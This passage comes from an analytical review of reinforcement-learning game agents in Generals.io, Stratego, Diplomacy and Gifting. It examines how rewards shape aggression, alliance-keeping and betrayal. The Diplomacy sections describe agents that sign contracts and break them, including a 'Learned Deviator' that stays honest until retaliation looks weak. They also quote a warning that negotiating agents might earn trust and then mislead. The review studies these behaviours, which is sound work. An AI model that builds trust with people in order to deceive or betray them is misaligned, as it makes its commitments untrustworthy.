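| Ahead, invasion | 0.60 | 15 |
| Behind, quiet move | −1 | −3 |
| Behind, invasion | −0.60 | −23.8 |

The agent with the win reward plays quietly when ahead and invades when behind, while the agent with the margin reward invades when ahead and plays quietly when behind. A win reward therefore changes when an agent is aggressive, because it removes the reason to keep attacking a beaten opponent and adds a reason to take large risks in a lost position.

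The win reward also does nothing to protect the loser. If two moves are both certain to win, the agent has no reason to prefer the less destructive one. If destroying the enemy's last few units raises the chance of winning from 99.0 to 99.5 per cent, the reward favours destroying them. Only a penalty for unnecessary destruction would discourage this, and neither AlphaGo nor AlphaStar had one.

In some games the objective is to win by as much as possible. Poker players try to win as many chips as they can, so aggressive betting suits the game. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the poker program Libratus beat champions in 2017 with aggressive bets larger than top players then used.

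Human examples can also hide what a reward teaches, as they did for AlphaStar. A program that learns without them gives clearer evidence, because its style must come from the rules, the reward and its opponents. The first AlphaGo began by imitating human games, but its successor AlphaGo Zero learned entirely from self-play. In an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, David Silver, one of its developers, says that AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the standard human corner openings and then replaced some of them with its own.

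### Generals.io: an aggressive agent and its successor

In the browser game Generals.io, two players expand across a grid, each seeing only the cells they own and the neighbouring ones. Each player has a base, called the general, which steadily produces units. Capturing a neutral castle takes 40 to 50 units, after which it also produces units steadily. Each ordinary cell a player owns adds one unit every 25 seconds. The first player to capture the enemy general wins, regardless of how much land and how many troops the loser has left, so quick wins are possible.

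Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, trained an agent on 16,320 games featuring strong human players, then improved it by self-play. With a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the agent quickly became aggressive. Most of the time it only gathered an army and attacked, and experienced players who defended well could beat it. It still won 68.8 per cent of its games against the agent that only imitated people, so the attacks worked against opponents less able to stop them.

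To correct this, the researchers added a bonus for changes in a score $\Phi$ that compares the two sides:

$$\Phi=0.3\,\Phi_{\text{land}}+0.3\,\Phi_{\text{army}}+0.4\,\Phi_{\text{castles}}$$

Each term is the logarithm of the agent's amount divided by the enemy's, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Suppose each side has 150 units and two castles, and a ratio of ten to one gives a value of 1. The agent spends 45 units to take a third castle. Its castle term rises by 0.176 and its army term falls by 0.155, so $\Phi$ goes up by $0.4\times0.176-0.3\times0.155\approx0.024$. The agent gets a small reward immediately for taking the castle, which might otherwise bring no reward until hundreds of moves later.

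The agent with the bonus won 71.9 per cent of 2,000 games against the one without it, and it took fewer unnecessary risks. A bonus of this form does not change which policy is best, so the constant attacking cannot have been the best way to win. It was a policy that the agent learned early in training and then failed to improve on. Attacking is a quick way to reach the enemy general when the opponent defends poorly, while the value of a castle takes far longer to learn.

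The improved agent still attacked, but it timed its attacks better. Straka and Schmid write that it often created small islands of its own cells inside enemy territory and launched surprise attacks from them. They cite two recorded games as examples but don't report how often this happened, so it is hard to tell how much the agent relied on the tactic. These attacks weren't betrayals, because the opponent had no reason to expect cooperation. The agent ranked among the top 25 players on the public ladder, though it won only about 10 per cent of its games against the top five.

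Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, then dropped both the human games and the bonus. Their new agent began with random moves, and its only reward was an undiscounted 1 or −1 at the end of each game. Because a random player hardly ever finds the enemy general, they first placed the two generals 2 to 6 steps apart, then widened the gap in stages to between 17 and 28. The agent therefore first trained on games that a quick strike could win.

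After seven days of training on four graphics processors, this agent came first in all ten weekly rankings of a two-month trial. It beat the player the community regards as the best ever by 189 games to 67, and another top player by 32 to 18. It also won 22 of 23 games against the 2025 agent and lost the other because of a failed connection. Its games against itself lasted about 730 turns on average, or six minutes at the site's normal speed. This suggests the two sides weren't simply rushing each other, although a long game can contain many attacks.

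The win reward did not inevitably produce the crude aggression seen in 2025. The new agent had a different network, training method and amount of practice, so practice alone may not explain the change. In a controlled comparison, the bonus mattered less as training continued. Agents with it led those without it by 150 rating points after 24 hours and by 90 after 48, and the final agent trained on roughly ten times as many game turns. However, the comparison measured only strength, and a strong agent is not necessarily peaceful.

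### Stratego: when to press and when to settle

Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's Flag. A player also wins if the opponent has no legal move left, and a draw is possible. Pieces reveal their rank only in battle, so players attack partly to learn what the opponent's pieces are.

In 2022 DeepMind presented DeepNash, which learned Stratego by self-play. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Vincent de Boer, a former world champion, predicted that it would do very well at the World Championship. It had just reached the top three on the online platform Gravon. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues are less impressed in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025). They point out that most strong players had already left Gravon, and that DeepNash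 won 19 games and lost 9 at the 2023 championship, losing to most of the top players it met.

Sokota and colleagues built Ataraxos, a program that plays Stratego. One network learns to arrange the pieces and another to move them, both by self-play from scratch, while a third learns to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. In July 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. It also won 38 of 40 games against visitors to that year's World Championship. According to Clubic's article *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego*, the study appeared in the 1 October 2026 issue of *Nature*.

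Ataraxos's training included a penalty that kept the program from settling too early on a few favourite moves. When the researchers relaxed the penalty too fast, the program improved rapidly at first, then stopped learning and often became easy to exploit, much like the aggressive Generals.io agent. A related problem arose in the search that Ataraxos runs before each move, which plays out possible continuations against its own network. With a penalty for straying from the trained policy, the search raised the program's rating from 2,095 to 2,218. Without that penalty, the rating fell to 1,733, because the search chose moves that worked only against the network's quirks.

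The players who faced Ataraxos described a style that was aggressive in some ways and cautious in others. It placed valuable pieces near the front more often than people do, and took gambles that some players thought arrogant. It was also readier than people to accept a draw in the opening when it stood to lose more than it would gain by pressing on, as happened in one game against Niemeijer. If a draw counts as half a win, for example, it is worth more than an attack that wins 45 per cent of the time and loses the rest. When Ataraxos was behind, it fought harder than people do, stalling and harassing its opponent in ways that some players consider rude. These are players' impressions, not counts, but the pattern is what one would expect from an agent rewarded only for results, which would attack when that improved its expected result and settle when it did not.

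## 2019 to 2022: Diplomacy without conversation

A Stratego player can make peace with their only opponent by not attacking, but a player of no-press Diplomacy has six opponents, needs help from some of them, and can signal to them only through the orders they give their units. Players offer an alliance by supporting a neighbour's army and threaten a neighbour by moving units to the border. Paquette, Lu and colleagues explain in *No Press Diplomacy* (2019) that players can even propose a draw by ordering a convoy to Switzerland, which no unit may enter.

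Between 2019 and 2022, most of the leading agents for Diplomacy without conversation started from records of human play. One learned only from the results of its own games, but it had trouble with other players, so its designers went back to using human data.

### DipNet before and after self-play

Paquette and colleagues built DipNet, a neural network that predicts the orders a human player would give. They trained it on 156,468 games, of which only 33,279 were no-press, meaning played without messages. In most of the others the players had talked, but the messages were missing from the records. The network's input is the board and the orders from the last movement phase, including who supported whom against whom, so it can infer which powers are currently friends. On games held back from training, it correctly predicted 61.3 per cent of single orders, when given the correct orders for the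 preceding units, and 23.5 per cent of complete sets of orders.

DipNet imitates human players, so it helps, attacks and betrays roughly as people did in similar positions. It is not trained on a reward, so its betrayals are not evidence that training to win produces betrayal. Imitation alone was enough to beat the older programs, the best of which was Albert, a rule-based bot that builds trust between powers even without messages. One DipNet playing against six Alberts won outright in 28.9 per cent of games, while one Albert playing against six DipNets won 5.8 per cent.

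Paquette and colleagues then had DipNet play against itself for about a million steps. The reward for a game was the average of two parts. The first, given during play, added a point for each supply centre gained and subtracted one for each centre lost. The second, given at the end, was 34 points for an outright win or, in a draw, a share of the 34 in proportion to centres held. Before any discount, a player who starts with 3 centres and finishes a draw with $c$, when every centre has an owner, gets $c-3$ from the first part and $c$ from the second, an average of $c-1.5$. Short of an outright win, the reward is therefore close to a plain count of centres, and a centre taken from an ally counts as much as one taken from an enemy.

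Self-play changed DipNet's behaviour more than its overall strength. Its rating on a scale covering all the agents fell from 28.1 to 27.4, which is not a significant difference. Paquette and colleagues counted how many support orders went to another power's units, and how many of those were effective, meaning the attack or defence would have failed without them.

| | Support orders given to another power | Share of those that were effective |
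|---|---|---|
| People, no messages | 14.7% | 7.7% |
| People, private messages | 14.4% | 23.6% |
| DipNet, imitation only | 7.4% | 10.2% |
| DipNet after self-play | 9.1% | 5.3% |

Multiplying the two columns gives the share of all support orders that rescued another power's move. The share is about 1.1 per cent for people without messages, 0.75 per cent for the imitator and 0.48 per cent after self-play. The self-trained agent therefore offered help more often, but a smaller share of its support orders were help that worked. Paquette and colleagues compare this with the independent learners that end up defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They did not count attacks on allies, so their figures show that cooperation got worse, but not that betrayal became more common. An agent that had become worse at matching its supports to its neighbours' moves would produce the same figures as one that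 had become less friendly.

### Best responses to past versions

Anthony and colleagues, at DeepMind, were the first to get clear gains from reinforcement learning in the seven-player game. Their method, best response policy iteration, also begins with a network that imitates human players. On each turn, the program draws a set of candidate orders for its own units and several guesses at what the other six players will do. It tries every candidate against the same guesses, evaluates the resulting positions with its value function, and plays the candidate with the highest average value. After many such games, a new network learns to predict the orders chosen and the results of the games, and the cycle repeats.

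The strongest variant predicted opponents' orders using a randomly chosen earlier version of the agent, which approximates fictitious play. Half of the candidate orders came from the original network trained to imitate humans, so the agent kept considering humanlike moves throughout training.

Seven equally strong players would each score 14.3 per cent on average. One agent of the strongest variant scored 19.4 per cent against six DipNets, and one DipNet scored 0.8 per cent against six agents of that variant. The agents remained easy to exploit. An opponent that used their own policy to compute its replies won up to 48 per cent of its games against six copies of an agent.

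Anthony and colleagues warned that, as such agents improved, one playing with messages might learn to establish trust and then use it to mislead other players. They proposed studying this inside games like Diplomacy. Their own agent calculates the effect of its orders only one turn ahead, so it can account for a betrayed neighbour's revenge only through its value function.

### What a centre is worth

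Designers also determined how much an agent gains by taking an ally's centres when they chose how to score drawn games. Anthony and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a win and, if the game ran out of time, split it equally among the survivors. DipNet's final reward divided the points according to how many centres each player held. The two agents that followed, DORA and Diplodocus, were trained with sum-of-squares scoring, which divides a draw in proportion to the square of each player's number of centres.

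Suppose four powers are left, one with 10 centres and three with 8 each, and the leader takes 4 centres from one of the others. If the game then ends in a draw, the leader's score is:

| Scoring of the draw | Before, with 10 centres | After, with 14 centres |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| In proportion to centres | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Sum-of-squares | 0.34 | 0.58 |

With equal shares, the attack gains nothing unless it leads to a win or to the elimination of another survivor. With sum-of-squares scoring, it immediately raises the attacker's score from $100/292$ to $196/340$, a gain of 0.23, of which 0.17 comes from the victim and 0.03 from each bystander. The designers' formula therefore creates a standing incentive to attack an ally with an undefended border. It does not favour eliminating the victim, however, since taking 2 centres from each of two rivals would score 0.59,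 slightly more than taking all 4 from one.

### DORA, trained from scratch

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* introduced DORA, which Facebook's AI laboratory trained without human games or bonuses during play. DORA began with random orders, and because a turn often allows more than $10^{20}$ legal combinations of orders, most of the work was finding sensible ones.

At each position, a proposal network suggests up to 50 sets of orders per player. The program uses regret matching to look for an approximate equilibrium of that single turn. Over 256 rounds, each player's choices shift towards the orders that would have done better than those it played, and the program uses the average over all rounds as its policy. The value network learns from the value of this equilibrium, and the proposal network learns to suggest the orders that appear in it.

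The program would miss any good set of orders that the network never proposes, so it also picks a place on the map, changes the orders of nearby units at random, and tests about a thousand of these variations. In a position from one game, Austria had more than four million legal sets of orders, and only two would have forced out a French army and blocked its retreat. Random sampling would have almost no chance of finding either.

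DORA performed best in a two-player variant in which France and Austria fight alone on the full map. Five leading players, including the top-ranked player of this variant on the site webDiplomacy, practised against it as much as they wanted and then played 26 counted games. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and 73 per cent as France, which wins about a third of games between equally strong agents. Corrected for luck, its average was 78 per cent.

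Self-play theory applies to this two-player game, but DORA had not reached an equilibrium. A program trained specifically to exploit it won about 86 per cent of games against even its strongest version, using a weakness that the best human specialists had not found when they lost to DORA.

The results in the seven-player game were very different. The comparison included SearchBot, a 2020 agent that learned from human games and searched one turn ahead, and another agent, related to DORA, that started from a human-imitating network and drew its candidate orders from that network throughout training.

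| Single agent | Six opponents, all copies of | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from the second run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-started relative | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-started relative | DORA | 3.2% |

Six copies of DORA easily beat any single outside agent, including a related agent that had started from human play and did far better than DORA against SearchBot. They also beat a DORA trained separately by the same method from a different random start. DORA was not simply weak, since a lone SearchBot did badly against six copies of it. Each training run seems to have produced agents that could coordinate with one another but not with outsiders.

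Agents trained in separate populations can learn incompatible conventions for support orders. Suppose France and Germany both want an English army out of Belgium. The French army in Burgundy can attack with German support from the Ruhr, or the German army can attack with French support, and either plan works. But if France comes from a population in which the French army attacks, and Germany from one in which the German army does, both attack without support and the English army stays. If each comes from a population in which the other country attacks, both support a move that nobody has ordered. Neither agent has made a mistake by the standards of the games in which it learned. The same mismatch happens with signals of friendship, choice of victim and the division of captured centres, all of which human players have settled with their own conventions.

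More self-play made the problem worse. The related agent that started from human play scored 36.3 per cent against six SearchBots after 50,000 training updates, 34.3 after 100,000 and 28.4 after 300,000. A version that could replace the human proposals with its own scored only 18.6 per cent after 300,000 updates.

The clash of conventions only partly explains DORA's poor results against people. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) entered a retrained DORA in a tournament against people. It scored 13 per cent over 50 games and ranked 32nd of 43. They then gave three expert players anonymous records of its games, and two found plain tactical blunders. The experts' other complaints concerned aggression. One said DORA started fights in regions where it had no business. Another said it often attacked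 too many players at once without considering that they would turn against it. In one game DORA, playing France, attacked Italy, its only ally. In another, playing Turkey, it kept playing as if Russia would not attack, which the expert attributed to a failure to allow for human vindictiveness.

DORA had little chance to learn about revenge, because it trained only against copies of itself, which chose each turn's orders by looking for an equilibrium from that point on. Its network also receives only the current board, the previous one and the recent orders, so a stab from two game years earlier is visible only through its effects on the board, whereas people remember who stabbed them. The experts' interpretation fits the idea that betrayal is less worthwhile when it is punished, but it rests on 21 games, and nobody counted how often DORA broke an alliance compared with a person in the same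 seat.

### Staying close to human play

To keep an agent compatible with people, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, devised a method called piKL. It needs an anchor policy $\tau$, here a network that imitates human players. Let $Q(a)$ be the expected score of a set of orders $a$, given what the other players are likely to do. Instead of choosing the orders with the highest $Q$, the player chooses probabilities $\pi(a)$ that maximise

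$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a)\;-\;\lambda\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)} .$$

The second sum, the KL divergence, is zero if the player behaves exactly like the anchor and grows as it departs from it. The number $\lambda$ sets the price of departing. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities adding up to 1, gives the rule

$$\pi(a)\;\propto\;\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}.$$

$Q$ depends on the other players' choices, which depend in turn on this player's, so the program applies the rule to all seven players over many rounds and averages $Q$ as it goes. Alongside $\lambda$, the search uses an extra smoothing term that shrinks towards zero over the rounds. Cicero, the Diplomacy agent that also talks, planned its moves with a version of piKL.

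Take an invented position in which people stay loyal to an ally 95 per cent of the time and stab, as players call a sudden attack on an ally, 5 per cent. The search expects a score of 0.20 from loyalty and 0.26 from the stab. By the rule,

$$\frac{\pi(\text{stab})}{\pi(\text{loyalty})}=\frac{0.05}{0.95}\,e^{0.06/\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=0.1$, the exponential is 1.82 and the probability of the stab is about 9 per cent; with $\lambda=0.01$, they are 403 and about 96 per cent. The two choices are equally likely when $\lambda$ is about 0.02. A player who follows the rule still betrays if the gain is large compared with $\lambda$, and the rarer a betrayal is among people, the larger that gain must be.

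### Diplodocus

Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta (formerly Facebook) combined this rule with DORA's style of self-play to train Diplodocus. Like DORA, Diplodocus trained for a sum-of-squares score, but human play influenced every step of its training because the anchor policy stayed fixed.

One value of $\lambda$ cannot describe all players, so the search treats each player as one of several types, from near-imitators to near-maximisers. Diplodocus plans each turn as if $\lambda$ were equally likely to be 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001. In the invented position, these types stab with probabilities of about 9, 96, 100 and 100 per cent, so Diplodocus would put the chance of a stab from that neighbour at about 76 per cent.

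For its own moves, Diplodocus uses $\lambda=0.0001$, except on the first turn, when it uses 0.01 to get more varied and human-like openings. At 0.0001, the 5 per cent stab becomes more likely than loyalty once its expected score is 0.0003 higher. The human anchor therefore hardly restrains Diplodocus directly, and the agent is close to a pure maximiser with a realistic model of human players. If it stays loyal, it must be because its value function, learned in games where the other players behaved somewhat like people, gives loyalty the higher score.

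The training produced two agents. Diplodocus-High trained with $\lambda$ values of 0.01 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-Low with 0.0001 and 0.1. Bakhtin and colleagues compared them with DORA and with BRBot, an agent trained to get the best score against six agents that only imitated human play. In each of 200 tournament games, one agent played against six people from a pool of 62. The people knew that one of the seven players was a program, but not which one.

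| Agent | Score in games between bots | Score against people | Rank among 43 tournament players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 28% | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 29% | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | 18% | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 13% | 32 |

Each agent played only 50 games against people, with a standard error of 3 or 4 points, and Bakhtin and colleagues say that the results do not prove that Diplodocus is better than the best humans or clearly distinguish it from BRBot. The bot games, with a standard error of 1 point, do distinguish the two agents, probably because BRBot learned to punish blunders that networks trained by imitation make and people mostly don't.

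Diplodocus-High remained good at predicting human moves as its score rose during training. DORA drifted away from human moves, and so did a version of it that started from human play. Starting from human play was therefore not enough to keep an agent close to it. Diplodocus-High stayed close because its training continued to penalize departures from human play.

### How the agents treated their allies

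The experts' comments are the best evidence of how these agents treated their neighbours, because Bakhtin and colleagues, like Paquette and colleagues before them, did not publish how often their agents broke alliances. Each expert read seven anonymous games by each agent, one for each country, and no two experts read the same games.

One of them found BRBot eager to signal friendship to all its neighbours at once but still ready to stab when it saw an opening, which made the signals look "a little duplicitous". Its designers did not program this behaviour. An agent trained only to maximise its own score against imitators of people would learn to make friendly moves if the imitators respond to them, and would have no reason to honour them afterwards. BRBot was less effective against people, since a signal sent to every neighbour is not a commitment to any of them.

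The experts disagreed about Diplodocus-High. One thought it played selfishly and put little value on cooperation. Another praised its discipline because it let weak allies survive even when its adjacent units could easily have taken their centres. Nobody had told the agent to spare anyone, but sum-of-squares scoring may have encouraged it to, since a centre taken from a large rival is worth more than one taken from a small ally. The expert who praised its discipline also saw games in which it started fights with every other player and ruined its own position.

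Experts disagreed about Diplodocus-Low's strength, rating it from "exceptional" to very weak. The expert who admired it most, and would have liked it as an ally, noticed that it seemed to reconsider its alliances every turn, so it sometimes abandoned a partnership before it had benefited from it. One would expect this of a near-maximiser that recalculates from scratch each turn and isn't bound by its earlier choices. DeepMind's experiments with contracts, published the same year, start from this weakness. The expert also found it too ready to gamble, and pointed out that it was playing to its scoring system.

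Markus Zijlstra, who worked on Cicero, contributed three first-hand stories about Diplodocus to the collection of surprising AI behaviour that Dharna and colleagues published in 2026. In one, Diplodocus signalled friendship to Austria and then attacked. In another, it gambled on a naval strategy as Germany, which has land neighbours on several sides. In the third, it abandoned its homeland as England. Only the attack on Austria was a betrayal, as the other two stories describe risks it took with its own position.

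Dharna and colleagues were looking for surprises, so the stories show what Diplodocus could do but not how often it did it. The story about England has a parallel in the blind reviews, where one expert described a game in which Diplodocus-Low, playing England, was in Portugal while Germany held Edinburgh. According to the expert, England kept its remaining home centres only because France and Germany were under attack from the south.

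## 2022: agents that make contracts and agents that break them

An agent that recalculates its best orders each turn cannot make reliable promises, because next turn's calculation may favour breaking them. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) let such agents commit themselves through contracts, which are agreements between two agents that limit the orders each may give on the next turn. The agents were the no-press players of Anthony and colleagues, which had learned by imitating people and then improved through reinforcement learning. The researchers froze the agents' networks, so no agent's style of play or judgement of positions changed during the experiments.

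Earlier programs had negotiated in Diplomacy, but some could not break their deals. *Agent Madoff* (2019) describes a testbed, BANDANA, that forced every player to carry out its deals. Kramár and colleagues also began with binding contracts, then let some agents break them.

### Peace contracts and exact moves

In the Mutual Proposal protocol, the only contract agents can make is peace. Each agent chooses which of the other six to propose it to, and two agents are at peace for the next turn only if both proposed it. An agent at peace may not move into a province its partner's units occupy, enter or hold a supply centre its partner owns, or help anyone else do so. It can be at peace with several neighbours at once and must then respect these limits for all of them.

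In the Propose-Choose protocol, each agent may offer every other agent one contract that lists the exact orders for every unit of both sides next turn. It then chooses one of the contracts it has made or received, of which there can be up to twelve. Two agents have a deal only if they choose the same contract. (An agent may also signal that it would accept either its own offer or its partner's. If both signal this and prefer different offers, the program picks one at random.) Each agent can therefore have only one partner per turn, and an agent that offers greedy terms will probably lose that partner to another agent.

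To decide whether to propose peace, an agent simulates the next turn many times. It draws orders for all seven players from the frozen policy, works out the resulting positions, and averages the value network's estimates of its own chance of winning. Then it repeats the calculation with the peace in force, redrawing only those orders of the two partners that would break it. If the second average is higher, the agent proposes peace. Both agents must propose peace for it to take effect, so they make peace only when it raises the estimated chances of both.

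Exact-move contracts are harder, because any legal set of orders for one side can go with any legal set for the other. The program samples plausible orders for each side, keeps those with the best weighted sum of the two sides' chances, and tests every pairing of what remains. To rank the pairings, it uses the Nash bargaining solution from game theory, which picks the deal with the largest value of

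$$(d_1-d_1^0)^+\,(d_2-d_2^0)^+$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the two players' chances of winning under the deal, $d_1^0$ and $d_2^0$ are their chances without it, and the plus sign turns a negative number into zero. In an invented case, France has a 10 per cent chance without a deal and Germany has 20, and the program has found three possible contracts:

| Contract | France's chance | Germany's chance | Sum of gains (points) | Product of gains |
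|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18% | 21% | 9 | 8 × 1 = 8 |
| B | 14% | 24% | 8 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| C | 13% | 25% | 8 | 3 × 5 = 15 |

Contract A brings the largest total gain, but Germany has little reason to sign it. The Nash rule picks B, which has the largest product of gains. Measuring Germany's chances in tenths of a point would multiply every product by ten, so the rule would still pick B, but C would then have the largest total gain.

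The 20 per cent estimate for Germany applies only if it signs no contracts, but it may have other offers. If a contract with Russia would give it 22 per cent, A becomes worse for Germany than no deal with France, B scores 4 × 2 = 8, and C scores 3 × 3 = 9, which makes C the best deal. The program allows for this by simulating bargaining between all the other pairs over several rounds and raising each player's no-deal estimate to match its best alternative. An agent with other offers therefore gets better terms, as a person would.

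### Negotiators against silent agents

Kramár and colleagues tested their agents in games with $k$ players of one type and $7-k$ of another, for every $k$ from 1 to 6, and divided one type's average win rate by the other's. In 10,000 games against silent agents, negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often with exact-move contracts and up to 1.56 times as often with peace contracts. Both types used the same policy and searched for orders in the same way, so the difference comes from the contracts. The advantage grew with the number of negotiators, since each had more partners to choose from.

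The ratio makes the benefit to each negotiator look larger than it is. If six negotiators each win 2.49 times as often as the one silent player, and the seven shares add up to one, each negotiator wins about 15.6 per cent of games and the silent player 6.3 per cent, compared with an equal share of 14.3 per cent. The negotiators gain little because they mostly compete with one another, while the player left out of the deals wins less than half its equal share.

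### Breaking a contract

The honest negotiators played against two kinds of deviators, agents that accept contracts and may then break them. Both kinds sign exactly the contracts an honest agent would sign. The Simple Deviator then chooses its orders as if it had signed nothing, so it keeps a contract only when its preferred orders happen to comply.

The Conditional Deviator simulates the next turn, assuming that its partner will keep the contract. It compares the best orders that respect the contract with the best orders that don't, and breaks the contract if doing so has a higher estimated value, however small the difference. This is especially dangerous when contracts specify exact moves. If France and Germany have agreed that the German army in Munich will go to Tyrolia while the French army in Burgundy goes to Marseilles, France knows that Munich will be empty. It can send the army from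 Burgundy to Munich and take a German home centre without support.

Simple Deviators clearly beat the honest negotiators, and Conditional Deviators won two or three times as often as the honest agents. A lone deviator that wins three times as often as each of its six rivals wins a third of all games. The honest agents were easy to exploit because they assumed that every contract would hold and kept signing with players who had broken their previous contract.

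These breaches are betrayals, but the designers wrote them in. The value network contributes only the estimates of when a breach pays.

### Cutting off contact and striking back

Kramár and colleagues gave the victims two possible responses, both of which last until the end of the game. A Binary Negotiator stops making contracts with any agent that has broken one with it. A sanctioning agent goes further and changes its goal. If player $j$ has broken a contract with it, sanctioning agent $i$ chooses orders to maximise

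$$V_i-\alpha V_j$$

where $V_i$ and $V_j$ are the two players' estimated chances of winning and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the grudge. With $\alpha=0$ there is no sanction, and as $\alpha$ grows the agent cares less and less about winning itself. The experiments used $\alpha=1$. If several players have broken contracts with the agent, it subtracts all their values.

For example, a sanctioning agent might have to choose between orders that give it a 16 per cent chance of winning and the deviator 20 per cent, and orders that give it 14 per cent and the deviator 12 per cent. An ordinary agent would choose the first because its own chance is higher. The sanctioning agent subtracts the deviator's chance from its own, which gives $16-20=-4$ for the first and $14-12=2$ for the second, so it chooses the second. This lowers its own chance by two percentage points and the deviator's by eight.

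When its partners honor their deals, a sanctioning agent plays exactly like an ordinary negotiator, so it keeps the benefits of making deals. Unlike tit-for-tat, it never cooperates again with a partner that has broken a deal.

Both responses helped. Binary Negotiators reduced the advantage of Conditional Deviators and in some line-ups did better than them, though the deviators could still have the advantage when there were only a few Binary Negotiators. When sanctioning agents outnumbered deviators, each deviator won much less often than each sanctioning agent. The Conditional Deviator was vulnerable to retaliation because it breaks a contract for any gain, however small, so it tends to make enemies early and then has to play the rest of the game against them.

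### A deviator that waits

To time its betrayal better, the Learned Deviator behaves like an honest negotiator until the first turn on which two conditions hold, then switches to the Conditional Deviator's behaviour.

One condition is that the immediate gain, $\phi$, is above a threshold. This gain is the estimated value of the best orders that break the contract minus that of the best orders that keep it. The other condition is that the strength of possible retaliation, $\psi$, is below a threshold. To measure it, the program estimates everyone's chances after the breach, finds the strongest player among the deviator's contract partners, and takes the smaller of two numbers: that partner's chance of winning, and the combined chance of everyone other than the partner and the deviator. Three invented positions show how this works:

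| Position after the breach | Deviator | Strongest partner | All others | $\psi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak partners | 50% | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Strong partner, strong others | 30% | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| One dominant partner | 40% | 55% | 5% | 5% |

A weak partner cannot do the deviator much harm. A dominant partner can, but the deviator is its only serious rival, and it would be trying to stop the deviator anyway. Betrayal is most dangerous in the middle row, where a strong partner has other players to fight and the breach gives it a reason to turn on the deviator instead.

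Kramár and colleagues chose the thresholds by trying a grid of values. For each pair of values, one Learned Deviator played more than 40,000 games against six sanctioning agents. The best settings gave these results:

| | Peace contracts | Exact-move contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the breach, in games with one | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of those games, in turns | 101 | 110 |
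| Games won, of those with a breach | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Extra wins compared with a sanctioning agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |

The Learned Deviator's 1.7 per cent advantage in wins is relative. It wins about 14.5 per cent of games and each sanctioning agent about 14.25, a difference of roughly one win in 400 games. The true difference may be smaller. Over 40,000 games with one winner each, a win rate near 14 per cent has a standard error of about 0.18 points, and a grid search tends to pick settings that did well partly by luck. Either way, almost all the advantage of breaking contracts had gone.

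The 53 per cent does not isolate the effect of betrayal, because the deviator breaks a contract only when nobody is well placed to punish it, and a player in that position has often nearly won already. Measuring what the breach added would require replaying the same positions with the contract kept.

The researchers point out that human players also sometimes keep their promises until one decisive betrayal late in the game, as Niculae and colleagues had found. They suggest that Diplomacy rewards this pattern whoever is playing. The resemblance is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the Learned Deviator was designed so that it could only be honest up to some turn and treacherous from then on. Tuning determined only the timing of the change.

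### How much the agents learned

Reinforcement learning produced the frozen policy and value networks in games without contracts. The researchers wrote everything else: the protocols, the bargaining, the decision to break contracts and the form of the punishment. The Learned Deviator learned only two numbers. No agent discovered that it could sign a contract and then break it, or learned to propose one as bait. Deviators negotiate as honest agents do and consider breaking a contract only when they choose their orders.

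The frozen networks also limit what the Conditional Deviator's failure can show. Its one-turn search relies on the value network to estimate losses from later retaliation, but that network was trained on games in which no agent retaliated for broken contracts. An agent that kept learning while playing against sanctioning agents could learn to predict those losses and might time its deviations better than a rule with two thresholds. The Learned Deviator's small remaining gain is therefore a lower limit on what a skilled deviator could achieve. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest training play and negotiation together.

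Agents had already learned to make contracts in a much smaller game. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) used a three-player game called Gifting, where each player starts with five chips of its own colour. On each turn, a player must give one of these chips to another player or throw it away. Whoever ends with the most chips wins a prize of 1, and tied winners share it. If everyone throws chips away, each gets a third. Two players who swap chips get a half each and leave the other with nothing, but each is tempted to take a gift and give none back.

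Independent learners soon threw away every chip. When the researchers replaced one of them with a program that returned its partner's gifts, the partner learned to give, so agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning could join an alliance but could not start one. With binding contracts, agents learned to sign and swap. They had more trouble when a contract only imposed a fine of 1 on a player who failed to deliver within six steps. An agent can avoid the fine by keeping its contracts or by never signing any. Refusing to sign is easier to learn early in training, when agents act at random and break most contracts. The researchers therefore made the agents offer randomly chosen contracts at least half the time during training. The agents first signed contracts to throw chips away together and only later signed contracts to swap them.

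Agents that could break contracts and be fined for it gave fewer chips than agents with binding contracts, which Hughes and colleagues attribute to occasional breaches. These breaches arose in training, unlike the deviators' breaches in Diplomacy. They don't look calculated, because the fine was as large as the whole prize and a player could hardly come out ahead by breaking a contract. Imperfect learning explains them at least as well.

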